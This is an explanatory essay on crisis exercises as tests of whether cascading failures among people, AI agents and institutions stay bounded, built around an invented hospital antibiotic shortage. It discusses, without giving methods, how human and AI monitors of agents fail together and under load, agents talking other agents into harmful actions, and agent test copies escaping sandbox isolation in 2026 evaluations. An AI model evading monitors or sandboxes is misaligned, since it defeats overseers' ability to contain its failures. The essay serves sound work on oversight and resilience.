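# Crisis simulations of people, AI agents and institutions as a test of whether failures stay bounded

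## What a crisis simulation is and who takes part

A crisis simulation, or exercise, is a staged emergency. Organisers invent a flood, an epidemic or a computer failure, participants decide how to respond or carry out the response, and someone works out the consequences. A run is one complete simulation, from start to finish. Emergency services, hospitals and armies hold exercises mainly because staff seldom face the worst emergencies in their ordinary work. In the United States, hospitals need periodic exercises for accreditation, and a law passed after Hurricane Katrina requires the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to run a national exercise programme.

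Most exercises test whether an organisation can respond to a certain kind of event. They can also test whether a failure stays bounded, meaning within limits of size, spread and duration set beforehand, or spreads from one organisation to the next. That question has become more pressing as organisations hand routine decisions to software that acts on its own.

### The hospital example

In an invented example, six hospitals in one region buy an antibiotic from the same supplier. At each hospital, an AI agent monitors the stock and writes the orders, and a pharmacist checks every order before it goes out. The supplier's own AI agents divide the available stock among customers. A public health authority keeps a reserve that it can release in a shortage.

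One morning the agent at the first hospital reads a stock of 900 vials as 90 and orders 810 vials that nobody needs. The pharmacist approves the order because it fits the low stock figure on the screen. The supplier's agents see a jump in demand and start to fill only part of each order. The agents at the other five hospitals see short deliveries and order extra as a reserve, which the supplier's agents read as still more demand. Some wards may run out within days, even though no factory has stopped and no additional patient has fallen ill. The first pharmacist could have prevented this by spending ten minutes counting the vials on the shelf.

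*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often towards a specified goal. The agents it covers combine a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with tools, memory and ways of passing messages. Its premise is that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group, because errors can pass from one agent to another and grow. It covers only agents that a single organisation configures and controls, and mostly leaves out the people around them.

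Neither simplification applies to the hospital case. It is a mixed system, meaning a set of people, AI agents and institutions whose actions affect one another. Nobody governs all of it. The pharmacist can stop one order, the supplier can change its rationing rule and the authority can open the reserve, but none of them sees the whole chain.

### Types of exercise

The usual scheme for sorting exercises comes from FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's guidance on planning, running and evaluating them. It is still in use. In a Federal Register notice (2026), FEMA proposes to keep collecting the programme's planning and reporting forms, which certain grants require, and estimates 471 submissions from 253 state, local and tribal governments.

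The scheme has seven types, which run roughly from the least realistic to the most.

| Type | What participants do | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations about plans and powers | The authority explains who may release the reserve |
| Workshop | Draft a plan or agreement together | The hospitals write a rule for sharing stock |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario with a facilitator | Pharmacists say what they would do about an order for 810 vials |
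| Game | Make moves, often in teams, under set rules and procedures | One team orders for the hospitals, another allocates for the supplier |
| Drill | Carry out a single function, usually in one organisation | One pharmacy recounts its shelves against the clock |
| Functional exercise | Do their own jobs in real time, while movements of goods and crews usually stay simulated | Everyone works the shortage from their own desks and no vial moves |
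| Full-scale exercise | Respond in real time with real staff and equipment, often across several organisations | The authority loads reserve stock onto lorries and delivers it |

The first four are discussion-based, so nobody deploys anything. The last three are operations-based, so staff, equipment or software carry out the response. More realistic exercises tend to cost more, which is one reason organisations hold so many tabletops.

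The ranking is only approximate. A drill uses real pharmacists and real shelves, but it tests one function in isolation, so a delay there cannot spread to others. In a game, only the players are real, but one team's order can disrupt another team's plan. Someone studying how failures spread might therefore learn more from the game. FEMA advises planners to make their exercises more complex over the years, but adds that they need not go through the types in order.

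The cheaper types of exercise cannot reveal certain problems. Jackson and McKay (2011), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, point out in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0* that an exercise without vehicles cannot include a vehicle that breaks down, or show that crews take longer to arrive than the plan assumes. They add that a planner who wants a clear tabletop will easily forget that news in a real emergency is confused and partly wrong, and the exercise then cannot reveal commanders acting on bad information. In the hospital case, bad information is the entire problem, so a facilitator who opens the discussion with "an ordering agent has misread its stock" has told the players the one fact they would have struggled to find.

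### The parts of an exercise

Planners set the objectives before they choose the emergency. FEMA wants objectives that an evaluator can measure. In its model example, the staff of a fictional Central City have fifteen minutes from first notification to alert the public to a hazardous material spill. Planners then write the scenario, a narrative or timeline of invented events that gives players the chance to meet or miss the objectives.

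Players respond to the scenario, usually in the roles they hold at work. Controllers manage the pace, evaluators record and judge what the players do, and observers only watch. The planners normally do not play because they know what is coming. If an organisation does not take part, controllers in a "simulation cell" phone and write to the players in its name. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it limits what a simulation can show about how failures spread, because a supplier played from a script will do only what the script's author thought of.

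An inject is a piece of news or a fault that the organisers introduce during a run. In larger exercises, controllers work from a master list that gives each inject's time, sender, recipient, message and the response the planners expect. FEMA's scheme also provides for "contingency injects", which controllers use when a player has not taken an expected step, to offer a second chance to meet the objective. These are useful in training but can ruin the result of a test of containment. If no pharmacist questions the order for 810 vials, the organisers should want to see what happens over the following days, and they cannot if a controller telephones to prompt a check.

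Someone must also decide what the players' moves lead to. This is called adjudication, a term from wargaming, the practice of rehearsing decisions in game form, whether or not they concern war. FEMA doesn't use the term in its guidance and says only that a game's designers may script the consequences in advance or leave them open until the players have moved. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, distinguish games by how people play them. In a quantitative game, players choose from a fixed set of moves and the rules determine the results. In a qualitative game, which includes most tabletops, players describe in their own words what they would do, and a moderator judges the outcome when it matters for the next step.

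The hospital case involves both sorts of judgement. If the supplier's agents ration by a formula, a rule can settle how much each hospital receives. An umpire has to decide whether a reassuring statement from the health authority persuades the hospitals to stop hoarding, and a different umpire might decide otherwise. If the simulated shortage ends because the umpire found the statement convincing, that result mostly reflects the umpire's opinion.

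Immediately afterwards, the players meet to discuss the exercise (a "hotwash"). The evaluators compare what happened with what the plans called for and look for the causes of any differences. Their findings go into an after-action report, which describes what happened and what should change, along with an improvement plan that gives each correction an owner and a deadline.

These reports are the main record of what exercises have found, but the published record is probably less blunt than the hotwash. Under FEMA's procedure, leaders of the participating organisations review the draft, and a meeting is then held to seek consensus on strengths and weaknesses. Practitioners told Jackson and McKay that there is an "art" to deciding what such a report includes. Many reports also carry a restricted marking that forbids quotation in open publications.

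### What exercises are for

Jackson and McKay list five purposes of exercises. Exercises can help people plan by exposing gaps before an event does. They help agencies coordinate by bringing together ones that rarely meet, and sometimes reveal that the plan leaves one out. They train staff in unfamiliar tasks. They can educate the public through news coverage. They can also be used to evaluate whether a plan works, and how well.

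Because exercises are expensive, sponsors often want one to serve several of these purposes, but the purposes require conflicting designs. A trainer will simplify the hospital scenario, stop to explain, and make sure every pharmacist eventually catches the error. An evaluator needs the pharmacists to work without hints, among dozens of ordinary orders, and has to accept that they may all miss it. Someone writing a new plan would rather stop at the first difficulty and discuss it for an hour, which makes it impossible to measure how long the response takes. Putting everyone in one room is best for coordination, but it hides the problem if the real weakness is that no hospital knows whom to call at the supplier.

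The evidence that exercises achieve these purposes is also uneven. For training, researchers can test participants before and after, and published studies report changes in what participants know. Methods for evaluation are much less settled. Jackson and McKay observe that completing an exercise demonstrates something about preparedness, though it is not always clear how much, or what. Testing whether a failure stays bounded is a kind of evaluation, so it depends on these weaker methods, and a successful training day is poor evidence that a failure would stay bounded.

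### Three things called an AI crisis simulation

Once AI enters the picture the name covers three quite different activities. They differ in which parts of the mixed system are really present.

In the oldest kind of simulation, people discuss a scripted crisis involving AI. Examples include the RAND exercises for officials and HAIWIRE, an open-source tabletop exercise that Hogan and Brennen describe. In HAIWIRE, participants draw a random AI incident, then a series of random injects, and work out a response to each. In these exercises, the people are real, and perhaps their plans and legal powers are too, but the AI exists only as text. In a hospital version, pharmacists and officials would read that an agent had over-ordered and argue about what to do next. They might well discover that nobody has the authority to suspend the supplier's agents, but they couldn't learn how those agents behave,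 because the agents' actions are scripted.

In the second kind of simulation, language models play the people, each as a stand-in for a person, a group or an institution. Hogan and Brennen's system, Snow Globe, works entirely in text. A "control" agent moderates, and each player agent receives the history of the game so far, a written persona such as "lawyer" or "data scientist", and a question about what it would do. A team agent collects its members' answers and has a designated leader combine them into one. In adversarial games, the control agent then prompts a model to combine the players' plans into a story of what happens next, so a model also adjudicates.

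A game of HAIWIRE takes a small group twenty minutes or more, while Snow Globe can run one with a language model in under a minute on a consumer graphics card, so organisers can repeat it many times. But a model standing in for a pharmacist has no real stock to count or customers to serve, and it only describes what a pharmacist might do. Hogan and Brennen note that a wargame without human players is, strictly speaking, a simulated wargame, though their software lets a person take any role, including the moderator's. The term "AI crisis simulation" can also be ambiguous, since it covers their HAIWIRE run, which involved no human players and no malfunctioning agent. A single model played the whole group of people, who were responding to an AI failure described on the cards.

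Working AI agents appear only in the third kind. A live agent acts as itself, with functioning tools, alongside people and institutions or stand-ins for them. *Development of a Disaster Simulation Research & Training Platform*, by Dai and Gottron, describes a project close to this that an institute at Carnegie Mellon University is developing with the American Red Cross. People distribute simulated shelter, food and specialist staff during a simulated flood, while one infrastructure failure leads to another and AI agents offer suggestions through a chat window. The software logs decisions in detail, and researchers can deliberately alter the agents' advice to see how far people rely on it. But the agents in the paper only give advice, so an agent's mistake does damage only if a person acts on it.

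In a hospital exercise of this third kind, the organisers would connect the hospitals' and the supplier's actual ordering agents to a copy of the ordering system, give one agent the wrong stock figure and let it order. They would have to seal the copy off from the real system, a precaution that proved inadequate in several agent evaluations in 2026. Pharmacists would check orders at their usual screens, with their usual workload, but the antibiotic and the patients would be imaginary. The health authority's role is harder to simulate realistically. An official on duty could take part and announce the release of the reserve, but might hesitate far longer if the stock were real and another region could need it the following week.

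## What it means for a failure to stay bounded

Suppose two of the six hospitals in the exercise go without the antibiotic for a day and a half. One observer says the failure was contained, since four hospitals never ran out, and another says it spread. They agree on what happened, so they disagree only because nobody set a limit for what would count as contained before the exercise began.

Before anyone can call a failure bounded, they have to state which harm counts, the limit on it, the time window, and the conditions under which the limit should hold. For the hospitals, the harm might be running out of an essential medicine, and the limit might be one hospital for no more than 48 hours. The conditions might be that one ordering agent misreads its stock while the factories work normally and the usual staff are on duty. The run above exceeded that limit because two hospitals ran out. If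 a fire had closed the factory the same morning, the conditions would not have been met, and the organisers could have concluded little about whether the claim was true.

British financial regulation already has a concept close to bounded failure. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, makes each firm set an "impact tolerance" for its important services. The PRA's *Impact tolerances* defines this as the maximum tolerable disruption to a service, measured in time and any other relevant metric. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* adds that firms must be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

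These tolerances apply to one firm's service at a time, so they do not limit how far a failure can spread across firms. If six hospitals each lacked the antibiotic for 47 hours, every one would meet an individual limit of 48 hours, but the failure would exceed a limit of one affected hospital.

A failure can stay bounded and still be terrible. If the limit is 48 hours, for example, a patient with a severe infection can die well before then. Whoever sets the limit is deciding how much harm is acceptable, which they can't learn from a simulation.

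### Related terms

People often use several other words as if they meant the same as "bounded". The hospital case separates them.

| Term | Meaning | Where it differs from "bounded" |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The failure never happens | One hospital runs out for 30 hours: bounded, but not prevented |
| Recoverable | The system can return to its earlier state | All six run out for a week, then deliveries refill the shelves: recoverable, but not bounded |
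| Resilient | The system keeps or regains its function despite shocks | All six run out for a week, but doctors treat everyone with substitutes: resilient, but not bounded |
| Gracefully degrading | Service worsens gradually instead of stopping at once | All six ration more tightly each day until none has any left: graceful, but not bounded |

The result in the resilience row depends on which harm the organisers counted. If they had counted untreated patients instead of missing medicines, the same week would have been well within bounds.

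*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure, defines "bounded deployment" as deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far its consequences reach. These limits make a failure more likely to stay bounded but don't guarantee it. The first hospital's agent could only order medicines, and a pharmacist had to approve each order, yet it still set off a regional shortage.

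### How one failure causes others

A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes others. In the simplest model, each failure causes m further failures on average. The first failure causes m others, those cause m² more, and so on. The expected total, 1 + m + m² + …, equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1. That is 2 failures at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99.

When m is close to 1, a small error in measuring it causes a large error in the predicted number of failures. If organisers can only say that m lies between 0.8 and 0.99, their prediction ranges from 5 failures to 100.

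Cascades also vary widely around the average. Suppose m is 0.9 and the number of follow-on failures has a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events. About 41% of first failures cause nothing further, while just under 2% grow to 100 failures or more. Someone who plays ten runs has about an 84% chance of seeing no cascade that large.

When m is above 1, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can spread through a large part of the system. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this for a fleet of AI agents with random links to one another, where each link passes on a fault with some probability. The average number of links times that probability corresponds to m. When this product is 1.2, the paper's equation implies that a large outbreak, if one occurs, reaches about 31% of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal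 Reserve but write in their own names, and they call the paper preliminary.

Their model also shows that two channels that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose faults spread at a rate of 0.8 through shared software and 0.4 through messages in which one agent talks another into a harmful action. Faults spreading through only one channel would die out. But if an agent reached by either channel can pass the fault on through both, the combined rate is 1.2 and the outbreak can keep growing. A team that tested only the software links would wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

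A low expected total describes the average across runs, so it does not ensure that every run stays within a limit of one hospital. Physical separation can give a firmer guarantee. If each hospital kept two days' supply in a locked cabinet that no software could order from or allocate, no chain of ordering errors could empty it in the first two days, whatever the value of m.

But separation only stops failures that spread through the connections it removes. It would not help if a contaminated batch were already in all six cabinets. Similarly, Nagaraj and Lee point out that dividing a fleet into isolated blocks confines an outbreak that starts in one place, but does not stop an attacker from starting one in every block.

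### Human review under load

In the hospital case, pharmacists are the main barrier, and the value of m depends on how busy they are. Suppose they can check 20 bad orders an hour and stop 90% of those they check. If 20 arrive in an hour, they stop 18 and 2 get through. If 200 arrive, they still check 20 and stop 18, so 182 get through, which is 91 times as many for a tenfold increase in bad orders.

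Suppose each bad order that gets through provokes three more. While the pharmacists keep up, one in ten gets through, so m is 0.3 and the chain ends after about 1.4 bad orders on average. At 200 an hour, 91% get through and m is about 2.7. Small tests therefore mislead, because an exercise with a single bad order could show that the system contains failures well, which would be accurate for that load but badly wrong for a crisis.

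Nagaraj and Lee build the same effect into a simulation of 500,000 sessions. In each session, an AI agent takes twelve consequential steps for a financial firm's customers. Reviewers look at the most suspicious actions first, up to their capacity, and block 90% of the harmful ones they see. An attack hits 3% of sessions and raises the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%. Harmful actions therefore come in bursts, and the reviewers see a smaller share of them during those bursts.

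Even with plenty of review, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still end in an irreversible transfer of money, which would mean roughly 660 a year for a firm with a million sessions a year. These figures are not a forecast, because all the parameters are illustrative and none are calibrated to a real firm. They do show that adding reviewers can stop reducing the risk before it is gone.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the agent should lose the power to make such transfers. That seems sensible, but their theorem that review can never substitute for removing the power is less impressive than it sounds, because it assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. The reviewers in their own simulation intercept many such actions.

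The constant 90% is probably generous too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed silent defects but felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes alert fatigue in health care, in which staff who see too many warnings respond less to the important ones. If this happened to the pharmacists, they would still check 20 orders an hour but catch fewer errors as the day went on.

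It is also hard to predict how much checking an agent will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A hospital that chose between them on accuracy alone could have to do about a third more checking than it planned.

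One remedy is to hold every order until somebody has read it. This stops bad orders from going out, but 200 bad orders placed in an hour then take ten hours to review, and genuine orders wait in the same queue.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check first. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some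 of the cars were blocking each other, so freeing one might mean moving another first. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, according to Smart Cities Dive.

A better remedy is to limit how much work reaches the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, beyond which the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more people. It also suggests adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. In the hospital exercise, organisers would need to run this test at 200 orders an hour as well as at 20.

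Another AI system could do the reviewing instead, since it can read thousands of orders an hour. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) objects that an AI reviewer brings back the risk of invented or mistaken output that the review was supposed to contain. This risk is more serious if the two systems make the same mistakes.

### Barriers that fail together

Suppose an AI monitor and a reviewer each miss 10% of bad orders. If their misses are independent, 1% of bad orders get past both. But if a fifth of each one's misses have a shared cause, that cause alone lets 2% of bad orders past both. Each misses another 8% independently, and those misses coincide on about 0.64% of bad orders (0.08 × 0.08), so about 2.6% get past both in total.

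This is a common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail for the same reason. Adding more barriers with the same weakness barely helps. With three independent barriers, the joint miss rate would be 0.1%, but if the shared cause defeats all three, the rate stays just above 2%.

The monitor and the reviewer are likely to fail for the same reasons if they rely on the same AI model. For example, the hospital's monitor might use a model to flag unusual orders, and the same model might write the summary that the pharmacist reads. If the model doesn't classify a stock figure of 90 as unusual, the monitor raises no flag and the summary mentions no problem. The two barriers may therefore protect the hospital little better than one would.

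Testing each barrier separately would not reveal whether their misses overlap, because each would miss 10% either way. The organisers would have to send the same bad orders through both barriers and count the ones that both missed. Out of 1,000 bad orders, they should expect both to miss about 10 if the misses are independent and about 26 if a fifth are shared.

The shared cause need not be an AI model. In the original example, the agent and the first pharmacist failed together because both trusted the stock figure on the screen. Replacing the agent's model would not have helped, but counting the stock on the shelf would have, because the count did not depend on the screen. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, lists access to the relevant facts among the requirements for effective oversight. The pharmacist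 had the authority to refuse the order but no independent information about the stock.

Common causes can also affect several organisations at once. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromised part of the AI supply chain, such as a model or an update service, can create a shared risk for otherwise independent organisations. In an illustrative calculation by Nagaraj and Lee, 256 agents with independent faults each need a reserve of $153 against bad outcomes, because a loss at one is usually offset by the absence of losses at others. If the 256 agents share a base model, each needs $782.

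Running a different model at every hospital would therefore help, though perhaps less than it seems. Nagaraj and Lee also conjecture that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they copy one another more when conditions get worse, though they say no experiment has yet tested this. In a shortage, for example, each agent might see deliveries fall, take this as evidence that others are hoarding, and hoard too.

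### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, argues that in some systems better or more independent barriers will never be enough. He developed this view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argues that two properties, when they occur together, make a major accident almost inevitable. The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes his definitions. "Interactive complexity" means that parts can affect one another outside the normal production sequence. "Tight coupling" means that there is no slack between two parts, so whatever happens in one directly affects the other. By "normal" he means that such accidents follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

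The hospital network has both properties. A misread figure at the first hospital affects the fifth through the supplier's rationing rule, which nobody designed to link hospitals. Low stocks then leave little time to work out what is happening.

Perrow adds that safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The hospitals might install a rule that suspends any agent whose order suddenly jumps. In a real epidemic, when orders should jump, that rule could cut off the hospitals with the most patients.

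He also sees a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires central command and strict procedure, because there's no time to argue, but complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, and he thinks no organisation can fully do both.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations study places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. As *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises, they attribute this record to backup channels, authority for the people closest to the danger, constant training, a culture that takes near misses seriously, and better use of simulation to imagine failures.

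The dispute is hard to settle with evidence, because twenty years without a disaster could mean that the organisation is reliable or that its rare accident hasn't happened yet. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from MIT, criticises both schools and calls Perrow unnecessarily pessimistic. It proposes analysing safety across the whole system, the approach behind the hazard-analysis method STPA.

Perrow's claim that some accidents will happen leaves room for containment, which limits how far a failure spreads after it has happened. Systems can also be given more slack. Perrow thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, and keeping three more days of antibiotic on each shelf would do something similar for the hospitals.

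The high-reliability approach is harder to transfer because an aircraft carrier has one crew, one command and one training programme, while six hospitals, a supplier and a health authority share none of these. Their backup channels also help only if those channels don't share a cause of failure.

### An imagined cascade

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a story on security writer Bruce Schneier's website, is a harder test of the definition. In July 2028 a minor bug hits a company that manages traffic for many internet services, setting off a chain of failures in which hundreds of people die. AI agents at those services start up replacement servers at other cloud firms. Agents there mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Other companies switch to servers on their own premises, demand for electricity jumps, and agents at the power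 utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of driverless cars pull over and trap ambulances. Meanwhile, retail investors' trading agents throw stock trading into chaos until the authorities close the markets.

The story is fiction and doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. The San Francisco blackout provides some evidence that a power cut can strand cars, but none for other links in the story, such as the claim that cloud traffic could overload the grid.

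Nobody in the story sets a limit, so the cascade is strictly neither bounded nor unbounded. Suppose regulators had decided beforehand that if a single internet company fails, no ambulance service should lose access to the roads for more than an hour. The cascade breaks that limit. If they had counted malfunctions instead, they might have found only the original bug, because most of the agents afterwards did what their owners wanted. The definition therefore has to be based on harm to people and services.

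The branching model also fits badly because it assumes that each failure resembles the last and causes others at a steady rate. A locked-out cloud customer, a blackout and a blocked ambulance have little in common, so nobody could estimate the later failures by watching the earlier ones.

Most of the steps are also protective measures. Moving to another cloud firm protects a website, locking out new customers protects the cloud firm, and a rolling blackout protects the grid. Each organisation limits its own harm by passing some of it to the next. If the power utility ran an exercise alone, with no cars or ambulances, the evaluators could reasonably record the rolling blackouts as a success because the grid stayed up.

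## Mapping a response and choosing which failures to cause

Planners are less likely to leave out the cars and ambulances if they map what a response depends on, and what depends on it, before choosing which failures to stage.

One way to do this is to adapt the methods engineers use to find weak points in machines, as *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010) does for disaster response. The goal is to estimate response reliability, the probability that a response system will deliver at least a given level of capability at a future incident. Most assessments of preparedness instead count staff, equipment and plans. A health authority with 10,000 vials in a warehouse would do well on such a count even if nobody on duty had the power to release them.

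### The four steps of response reliability analysis

Analysts first map the response by listing the tasks, what each task needs from the others, and what it means for each to go well. One example, from work published by RAND, is evacuating people who have no cars. This takes vehicles and drivers, but also someone to organise the boarding, announcements that buses are coming, information about where those people live, and managers who can coordinate all of this in time.

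The map leaves out which organisation performs each task. This makes it easier to see where one organisation's job ends and another's begins, which planners tend to miss. A practitioner told the RAND team that agencies still do much of their planning alone.

The analysts then list failure modes, the observable ways each part can fail. Jackson and McKay sort these into problems with planning, equipment, people and the outside environment. Analysts usually draw them as a failure tree, which starts from an unwanted result and works back to its causes. Any one of the causes joined by an OR is enough to produce the result, while causes joined by an AND must occur together. In RAND's tree for an emergency operations centre, damage to the building stops the centre's work only if the plan for continuing elsewhere is also missing or fails.

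In the hospital case, the unwanted result might be that the authority does not release its reserve. This could happen because nobody reports the shortage, OR no lorry is available, OR the responsible official is away AND the deputy cannot legally sign. If the official is away 10% of the time, the deputy cannot legally sign 20% of the time, and the two are independent, both happen together 2% of the time.

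The third step is to estimate how likely each failure is, from past incidents or expert judgement. The fourth is to assess the effects of each failure, which may stop a response entirely or reduce what it can deliver. A failure in the last hour of a response does much less damage than the same failure at the start.

RAND works through a deliberately simple case, in which 300 responders must bring a medical treatment to people within a fixed time. Each can treat about five people, so the planned capacity is 1,500. The team invents ten failure modes, with probabilities from 0.5% to 7.5%. Two stop the response, and the rest slow it down or reduce the number of responders. One of the ten is the absence of a key leader, which affects five of the nine tasks on the map.

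The team then simulated the response 1,000 times. The ten failures reduced the average number of people treated from 1,448 to 1,382, a loss of less than 5%. The system almost always coped with incidents of up to about 1,000 patients and had a better than 90% chance of coping with 1,200 to 1,300, but its reliability fell steeply beyond that. When the team made the failures five times as likely and the partial ones five times as damaging, the average fell to 549. All these inputs are invented, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about any real emergency service.

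### A reliability curve for the reserve

We can do the same calculation by hand for the hospitals' reserve. Suppose the reserve can serve 1,000 patients a day if everything works. Slow coordination between the authority and the hospitals has a probability of 0.2 and cuts capacity by 10%. A breakdown that forces staff to order by hand has a probability of 0.1 and cuts it by 40%. Missing legal authority has a probability of 0.02 and stops the release altogether. If the three are independent, there are five possible capacities.

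| What goes wrong | Patients served a day | Probability | Chance of serving at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Slow coordination only | 900 | 17.6% | 88.2% |
| Manual ordering only | 600 | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| Both of these | 540 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Legal authority missing | 0 | 2.0% | 100% |

The first probability, 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.98, is the chance that none of the three failures occurs. Plotting the last column against the number of patients gives the reliability curve. The reserve has a 71% chance of reaching its full capacity, an 88% chance of serving at least 900 patients and a 98% chance of serving at least 500.

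The curve can help show whether a failure will stay contained if someone first converts the limit on its spread into a required capacity. If the reserve must serve 600 patients a day to keep the shortage to one hospital, it will do so 96% of the time, but only 71% of the time if it must serve 950.

RAND also proposes the area under the curve as a single measure for comparing improvements. Here that area equals the average capacity, 922 patients a day. Eliminating the manual ordering problem would raise it to 960, while eliminating either slow coordination or the legal problem would raise it to 941.

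By this measure, the two options have the same average effect, but they prevent different failures. Better coordination raises the chance of serving all 1,000 patients from 71% to 88% but does not help in a crisis with only 500. Settling the legal question barely improves the chance at 1,000, but it matters much more for containment because it removes the only failure that could leave the hospitals with nothing. An authority worried about rare disasters should probably settle the legal question first.

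Adding capacity sometimes helps more than fixing a failure. In RAND's simple case, raising the treatment rate by just under 2% gained more than removing any one of the five failures the team tested individually. But in the version with much worse failures, stopping a flood of calls from people who did not need help gained almost six times as much as a similar increase in capacity.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that failures are independent. Suppose a single network outage causes every case of manual ordering and also always slows coordination, while the total probability of each failure stays the same. The chance of full capacity then rises from 71% to 78%, because the failures occur together more often. But the chance of serving fewer than 600 patients also rises, from 4% to 12%. An analyst who looked only at the chance of full capacity would think the shared cause had made the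 system safer.

RAND acknowledges that its method treats each failure separately and so misses small failures that pile up until the whole response collapses.

### The chlorine model and the after-action reports

For a more realistic test, the RAND team modelled the response to a large chlorine leak from an industrial tank. The gas drifts downwind, so responders have to treat people it has already reached while warning or evacuating those in its path. The model runs from the first report of the leak until victims arrive at hospital. It leaves out hospital treatment and attempts to stop the leak.

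The team drew 24 failure trees for this response. Nineteen cover particular tasks, such as running the operations centre or retrieving victims, and five cover problems that recur throughout, including communications and resource shortages. Every task tree depends on at least two other trees. Communications and resource shortages appear in the most other trees. Perimeter control comes next, because people who get past the perimeter can disrupt management, staging areas and treatment.

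Some of the connections form loops. Commanders need to make good decisions to assess the scene, tired commanders make worse decisions, and preventing fatigue and injury requires a good assessment of the scene. The team concluded that these loops made it practically impossible to give a simple count of the places where one failure would harm the response. This also makes it hard to get a single containment probability from a large map.

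The team also looked for these failures in 70 after-action reports on 65 operations. All but two of the reports described real incidents. The team revised its list of failures while reading the first half of the reports, then froze the list and rechecked those reports against the final version.

They looked more closely at the response to the chlorine release at Graniteville, South Carolina, which followed a train collision in January 2005 that killed nine people. They sorted the failures in that response by the part of the model where they occurred and assigned each a level of consequence.

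The reports were a poor source for the last step of the method because they lacked consistent information on how much damage each failure did. The team therefore could not draw a reliability curve for the chlorine response, although it had drawn one for the invented response. As an easy improvement, it suggested that every after-action report include an estimate of how serious each problem was.

Even with that change, the frequency of a failure in such reports would not measure its probability, because the 70 reports were a convenience sample and each contains only the problems its writers noticed and chose to include. The reports can show that a failure happens in practice, which is often sufficient reason to put it in an exercise.

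Jackson and McKay explain how planners can use the trees for this purpose. Suppose a hazardous materials team does badly in a chemical weapons exercise, and the tree shows that the trouble began with radio communications. Planners could test the same weakness in a flood exercise, instead of holding another one with hazardous materials, and learn about floods as well. Planners can also use the trees as a menu of injects, which the participating organisations can negotiate over so that each one's weak points get tested.

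### Failures in which nothing breaks

Failure trees work best when something breaks, but in the hospital case most of the damage comes from software that does what its owners wanted. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, instead treats an accident as a loss of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an institution, acts on a process, receives feedback about it and has a model of it. If that model is wrong, an accident can happen even though every component works.

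Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that can lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who can act on what, and what information comes back. For each action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it too early or too late, or continue it for too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

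Suppose each of the six hospitals uses 100 vials a day and the supplier ships 600. On the first morning, the first hospital orders 810 by mistake and the other five order 100 each, for a total of 1,310. The supplier's agents divide the 600 vials in proportion to the orders. The first hospital receives about 371 vials, and each of the others receives about 46.

The next day the first hospital orders nothing. Four of the others order 200 each to be safe, and the last orders the 100 it needs. Orders total 900, so the last hospital receives only 67 vials. There are enough vials for everyone, but under the rationing rule the hospitals that order too much get more. A rumour of a shortage could have led to the same over-ordering even if no one had misread a stock figure.

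A failure tree for the last hospital's shortage would probably include a wrong stock figure, a missed check, a lost delivery and a stopped factory. Fixing all four would leave the rationing rule in place. An analyst using STPA would ask what information the supplier's agents have when they cut deliveries. They receive orders but no data on stocks or patients, so they treat every order as a need. The health authority can release the reserve, but it may also lack ordering data until a hospital complains. Possible remedies include sending stock counts to the supplier and rationing by past use.

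An analyst who has already thought of the rationing rule can add it to a failure tree, but STPA prompts the analyst to think of it. STPA does not produce probabilities, however, so the hospitals cannot use it to decide which of two gaps to close first. The two methods are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

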